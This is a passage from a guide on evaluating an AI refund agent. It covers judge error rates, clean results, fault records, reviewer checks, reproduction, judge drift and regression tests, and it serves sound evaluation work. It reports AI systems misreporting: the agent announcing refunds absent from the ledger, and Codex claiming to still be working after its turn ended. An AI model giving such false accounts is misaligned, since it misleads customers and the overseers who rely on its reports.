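The same caution applies to an oracle that raises no false alarms in testing. One judge in *trajectory-judge* flagged none of 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If the rate were that high and 5% of runs in ordinary use were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

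### When nothing is flagged and sensitivity is unknown

If an oracle would never flag anything, the share of conversations in which it catches a failure must be zero:

*p* × *Se* = 0.

With a clean result, either the agent never fails or the oracle never detects its failures, and the results can't show which. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help, as with the ordering agent's release gate that Zhang and colleagues studied, because the formula becomes 0/0 when sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1. Only outside evidence, such as human review or planted faults, can show which explanation is true.

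Finding no flags at all can be a reason to distrust the evaluation. The refund company's transcript-only judge has a specificity of 96%, so it should wrongly flag about 4% of clean conversations, or 12 in 300. If its errors are independent, the chance that it raises no false alarms in 300 clean conversations is 0.96³⁰⁰, or about one in 200,000. Even with a specificity of 98%, it should raise about six false alarms, and the chance of none would be 0.2%.

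The more likely explanation is that the judge has stopped running, or that the software records a pass whenever it can't read the judge's answer. The new conversations may instead be much easier to judge than those in the calibration set. The company can tell these apart by sending a few obvious planted failures through the whole evaluation. If they don't appear in the final report, the clean result is no evidence that the conversations were free of failures.

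It makes sense to include planted failures in every run and leave them out of the reported failure rate. They matter most when the oracle consists only of code, because a correct database query raises no false alarms, so a lack of false alarms isn't a warning sign.

### How to word a clean result

"The agent does not announce false refunds" claims far more than 300 conversations can show. "No failures found" is accurate, but it leaves out how hard the evaluation looked. A better statement gives the number of conversations, what happened to the flags, the oracle's measured sensitivity, the resulting limit and the conditions tested. This one is invented:

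> In 300 independent test conversations, the judge flagged 11 messages. Staff compared each one with the ledger and found no false refund announcements. The judge had previously flagged 40 of 50 known failures. If it caught the same share in this test, the failure rate is below about 1.25%, with 95% confidence. This applies to the tested version of the agent and to English conversations about failed or delayed refunds.

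If the 50 known failures were planted, the statement should mention it, because the judge may catch fewer natural ones. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the statement has to be much weaker:

> The evaluation flagged no messages in 300 test conversations. Nobody has measured what share of real failures it detects, so this result does not put an upper bound on the failure rate.

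## A completed record, and how to review one

The refund company can now fill in all twelve fields. The table below shows two versions of its record, both invented. The first relies on the transcript-only judge, and the second adds the ledger check.

| Field | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and source | The agent announces a refund only if the payment ledger contains it. Source: the company's refund policy. | Unchanged |
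| Fault statement | The agent tells a customer that the company has issued a refund for an order, and the ledger contains no refund for that order when the message reaches the customer. | Unchanged |
| Trigger conditions | The refund request fails, times out or returns an unclear answer; the customer asks for confirmation. | Unchanged |
| System under test | Release 7 of the agent, with its model, prompt, tools, settings and harness | Unchanged |
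| Inputs and runs | 1,000 different conversations, one run each | The same inputs, run again |
| Evidence and observation point | The transcript as the customer receives it, after any filter | Also the refund tool's calls and replies, and the ledger entries when each message arrives |
| Oracle and version | LLM judge, instructions version 1: does the agent announce a refund that doesn't exist? | Code checks the ledger. If there is no refund, the judge (instructions version 2) decides whether the message announces one. |
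| Tolerance | 2% of conversations, set before the run | Unchanged |
| Severity criteria | Four levels, from minor to critical, based on what would plausibly happen to the customer | Unchanged |
| Oracle's error rates | Flagged 40 of 50 faulty and 6 of 150 clean conversations (sensitivity 80%, specificity 96%) | Not measured |
| Verdict rule | Fewer than 27 flags: within tolerance. At least 84: above it. Otherwise: undecided. One confirmed critical failure rejects the release. A person reviews runs without a verdict. | New flag limits to be set before the run; the rest unchanged |
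| Owner and date | Support quality team; run on 9 November 2026 | Same team; revised on 16 November 2026 |
| **Result** | 68 flags; corrected failure rate 3.7%, 95% interval from 0% to about 8%. **Undecided** | None yet |

The first version ends in "undecided" because 68 flags fall between the two limits. Staff also haven't compared the flagged conversations with the ledger, so nobody knows whether any of them contains a critical failure.

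The judge's old error rates don't apply to the second version, because the judge now answers a narrower question. Staff can reuse the old calibration conversations, but they must recount the errors. Some of the 150 clean conversations contained a genuine refund, and the code now passes those without calling the judge, so the company has to measure false alarms only on conversations where no refund exists and the agent doesn't claim one.

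Staff also need to run the prepared test cases on the ledger query. They can then set new flag limits and repeat the run. The repeat is necessary because the first run stored no ledger entries.

### The reviewer's five checks

The reviewer should be someone who did not help write the record. They start by labelling five fresh transcripts, with the matching ledger entries, using only the fault statement and its examples, and the owner labels the same five separately. If the two would disagree on 20% of conversations, there is a 67% chance that five random transcripts will include a disagreement, so it helps to include some borderline messages. The reviewer returns the record if the wording of the fault statement caused a disagreement. "Your refund is being processed" could easily cause one, because the company has not yet decided whether it counts.

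Next, the reviewer takes a refund message that the company has already confirmed was false, runs the conversation through the evaluation, and follows it to the release decision. The reviewer sends the record back if the evaluation doesn't store the message, the form has no category for it, or the release decision doesn't use the result. Tracing one message this way could have revealed that the ordering agent's release gate never used its judge's scores. If the judge misses the message, the reviewer should try another confirmed false message, since this judge misses a fifth of failures. Two misses in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so they are a reason to send the record back.

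The reviewer then asks for the judge's ten misses as well as its six false alarms. The reviewer returns any record that reports only false alarms, or whose misses share a feature that is common in the test. For example, if eight of the ten misses involved payment timeouts, a sensitivity of 80% would be too optimistic for a test full of timeouts.

A check can miss many faults without anyone noticing. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reports that in one experiment, an automatic rubric marked 56.2% of a placebo group's answers correct. The figure was 5.0% in separate model-based ratings made without knowing which group an answer came from.

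Fourth, the reviewer checks whether anyone filled in or changed fields after seeing the results. To do this, the reviewer compares the dates of the tolerance, the verdict rule and the judge's instructions with the date of the first results. Changes to the instructions are easy to overlook, but they can produce almost any finding.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any sizeable share of "AI" labels had to be wrong, but some combinations of prompt and settings still produced that result. In 73.9% of those cases, the false finding disappeared when they used the same combination with the next model released. If the refund company changed its judge's instructions after seeing results, the reviewer should ask for new error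 rates and a run on fresh conversations.

Some choices have to be made after the data exist, and the record must label them as such. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) separates these from choices made beforehand, and identifies its margin of five percentage points as one of the later ones. The reviewer should return a record that bases a pass on a tolerance chosen after the data existed.

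*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical advice, has a table that compares each planned test with the one actually run. The plan excluded empty replies, but the analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a harm score of 4. Readers can see from the table how much this change mattered, because under the original plan the hypothesis held for five of the six models, all except GPT-5.2.

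If nobody recorded a piece of information at the time, the record should leave it blank, without a later guess. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* states that the rating files do not identify the models behind its ratings, and gives no guesses.

Finally, the reviewer works out the verdict from the counts and the rule before looking at the owner's conclusion. Here, 68 flags mean "undecided". The reviewer returns the record if it gives any other verdict, even "fail, because 3.7% is more than 2%". An owner who thinks the rule is poor can change it for the next run.

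### What maintainers need to reproduce a fault

A record can pass all five checks and still lack the information engineers need to repair the fault. Chen and colleagues studied 255 agent bug reports and found that the most common symptom, with 108 cases, was a silent error, meaning a wrong result without any warning. To reproduce such a bug, maintainers need the model's exact output, the arguments it passed to tools, the log of tool calls and the text in the model's context. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the user's location, because local laws can matter.

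Engineers also need the exact build that customers use. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff missed the Claude Code faults described earlier partly because they were using different builds.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested how well saved information can recreate a failure. They replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, without calling the model again. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the recorded output, database changes and verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

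Most of the difference was harmless text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and the verdict, the two methods matched 66 and 70 runs. A record should therefore specify what counts as reproducing the fault. For the refund agent, the fault is reproduced when a message announces a refund that isn't in the ledger, whatever the wording.

To decide whether the model or the software around it needs repair, engineers can replay the model's recorded response and change only the software. In one case from the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini-CLI passed a valid commit message to the command line, which treated part of the text as a command and removed it. The software needed repair because the model's message was correct.

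Responsibility is less clear when the model makes something up. In another case, Codex told a user it was still working after its turn had ended. The user suggested a notification for runs that stop unexpectedly, but a developer replied that little could be done except improve the model. With the notification, the user would still have known that the work had stopped.

Developers' choices varied with the type of bug. When a model supplied unexpected values to a tool, they changed the harness in 22 of 62 cases and blamed the model in five. When a model ignored instructions, they changed the harness in 11 of 67 cases and blamed the model in 22. These figures show where developers chose to make repairs, which may not be where the problem began. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) relied on documented fixes and verified answers to identify the causes of agent bugs. A company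 can likewise leave the cause as "unknown" until a repair has worked.

For the refund agent, engineers can start by checking what the payment tool returned. If the tool reported success after a failed request, the software gave the model false information. If the tool clearly reported a failure and the agent announced a refund anyway, the fault is in the model or its prompt. Even then, the quickest fix may be in the software, such as a ledger check that blocks false announcements before they reach the customer.

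### Keeping the record up to date

A change to the system or the evaluation makes some fields invalid but leaves others usable.

| What changed | What the company has to redo |
|---|---|
| The agent's model or prompt | System under test, oracle's error rates, result |
| Tools or payment software | System under test, trigger conditions, evidence, tests of the ledger query, oracle's error rates, result |
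| The judge's version or instructions | Oracle, its error rates, result; saved conversations can be graded again |
| The output filter | System under test, evidence after the filter, oracle's error rates, result |
| The user population | Inputs, trigger conditions, customer facts used for severity, oracle's error rates, result |

New error rates also require new flag limits. The requirement and the fault statement normally stay the same through all of these changes. The tolerance may need to change if the number of users grows a lot, because 2% would then allow many more false messages.

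Changes to the judge need special care. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three models that graded research proposals. One update made the judge more lenient. After another, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. The paper proposes a check of about 200 calls to decide whether to adjust the new judge's scores, grade everything again or stop using that judge. Rerunning the refund company's 200 calibration conversations would take about as many calls.

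Smaller checks can also work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that all five version changes in an essay-grading study altered how harshly the judge scored. Regrading 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the changes, but the smallest shift needed about 100. One provider withdrew access to a judge during the study, so a company should save the judge's verdicts in case it can't rerun the judge later.

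Editing the judge's instructions may have less effect than expected. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criteria for medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in another. If the refund company adds "your refund is being processed" to the judge's list of examples, it still has to check that the judge applies the new rule.

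Some providers update a judge without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) handles this by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes in the product can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In a test with an unannounced version change, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. It was also correct in 110 of 120 runs where the judge's prompt had become stricter.

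### Closing a fault and testing for its return

A clean rerun is not enough to close a fault. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed tasks from multi-agent systems three times each, without any repair. The same failure returned in only 68% of attempts, and in all three attempts for 41% of the tasks. If every failure were equally repeatable, about 31% of tasks would have failed the same way all three times, so some failures return almost every time and others only occasionally.

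A task can still fail after the original failure disappears. Retrying whole tasks, even with feedback on the failed answer, fixed at most 6.9% of them within three attempts, so most runs that avoided the original failure must have failed in another way.

The company also has to test the unrepaired version. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five past failures of a coding agent with and without their fixes. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't return even without the fix. The study covers only one person's files and three runs per condition, but it shows how a team could credit a repair that no longer has any effect.

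The owner can close the refund fault when the old version still fails the test, the repaired version meets the verdict rule with current error rates, and the company's other fault tests still pass. If the old version failed a particular scenario in 20% of runs, the repaired version needs at least 14 clean runs of that scenario, because the old version would pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time. If the old version no longer fails at all, the fault should be marked "not reproduced" rather than "fixed".

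The conversation that exposed the fault then becomes a regression test, which the company repeats after later changes to check that the fault has not returned. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping past failures in a fixed set of tests and running that set automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the source documents change.

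A regression test has to rerun the repaired part. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) turned six recorded incidents into tests, including one in which a tool used an order number to set a refund amount. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Tests that ran the tool live caught 51 of the changes, including every one that would have allowed the original unsafe action. Tests that replayed every recorded response caught none, because they never ran the altered code. Each recording covers only one input, so 110 of the changes were impossible to catch with these recordings.

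Chawla and Koul simulated the model's responses, which works for testing a repair in the software. If the refund company adds a ledger check before messages go out, it can replay the same false message and confirm that the check blocks it. But if the company changes the prompt, the model has to write a new reply, and the company needs many runs to test the change.

A person should also confirm that the new test fails on the old version. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) simulated developers who accepted AI-written tests without checking them. The tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct for 8.4% to 16.9% of the planted faults.

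### Recording a disputed verdict

Suppose the judge flags "your refund is being processed" and a product manager objects because the request was still pending. The owner should leave the original verdict in place and add an entry below it with the date, the objection, the evidence, the decision, who made it and why. Luan and colleagues kept both the original and final labels in their data. Three people labelled each failure independently, and a fourth made the final decision. The final categories differed from the combined original labels in 113 of 536 cases, which would not show if they had kept only the final categories.

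Someone other than the person who raised a dispute should settle it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) sends a round of grading to a human when two LLM judges disagree on more than 25% of it, and the human's verdict is final.

If the decision changes what counts as a fault, the company has to write a new version of the fault statement and apply it to every similar message. Otherwise, people could remove failures one at a time by disputing only the verdicts they dislike. While a dispute is open, the owner can work out the overall result twice, counting the message first as a failure and then as acceptable. If the overall verdict is the same both times, the release decision doesn't have to wait.
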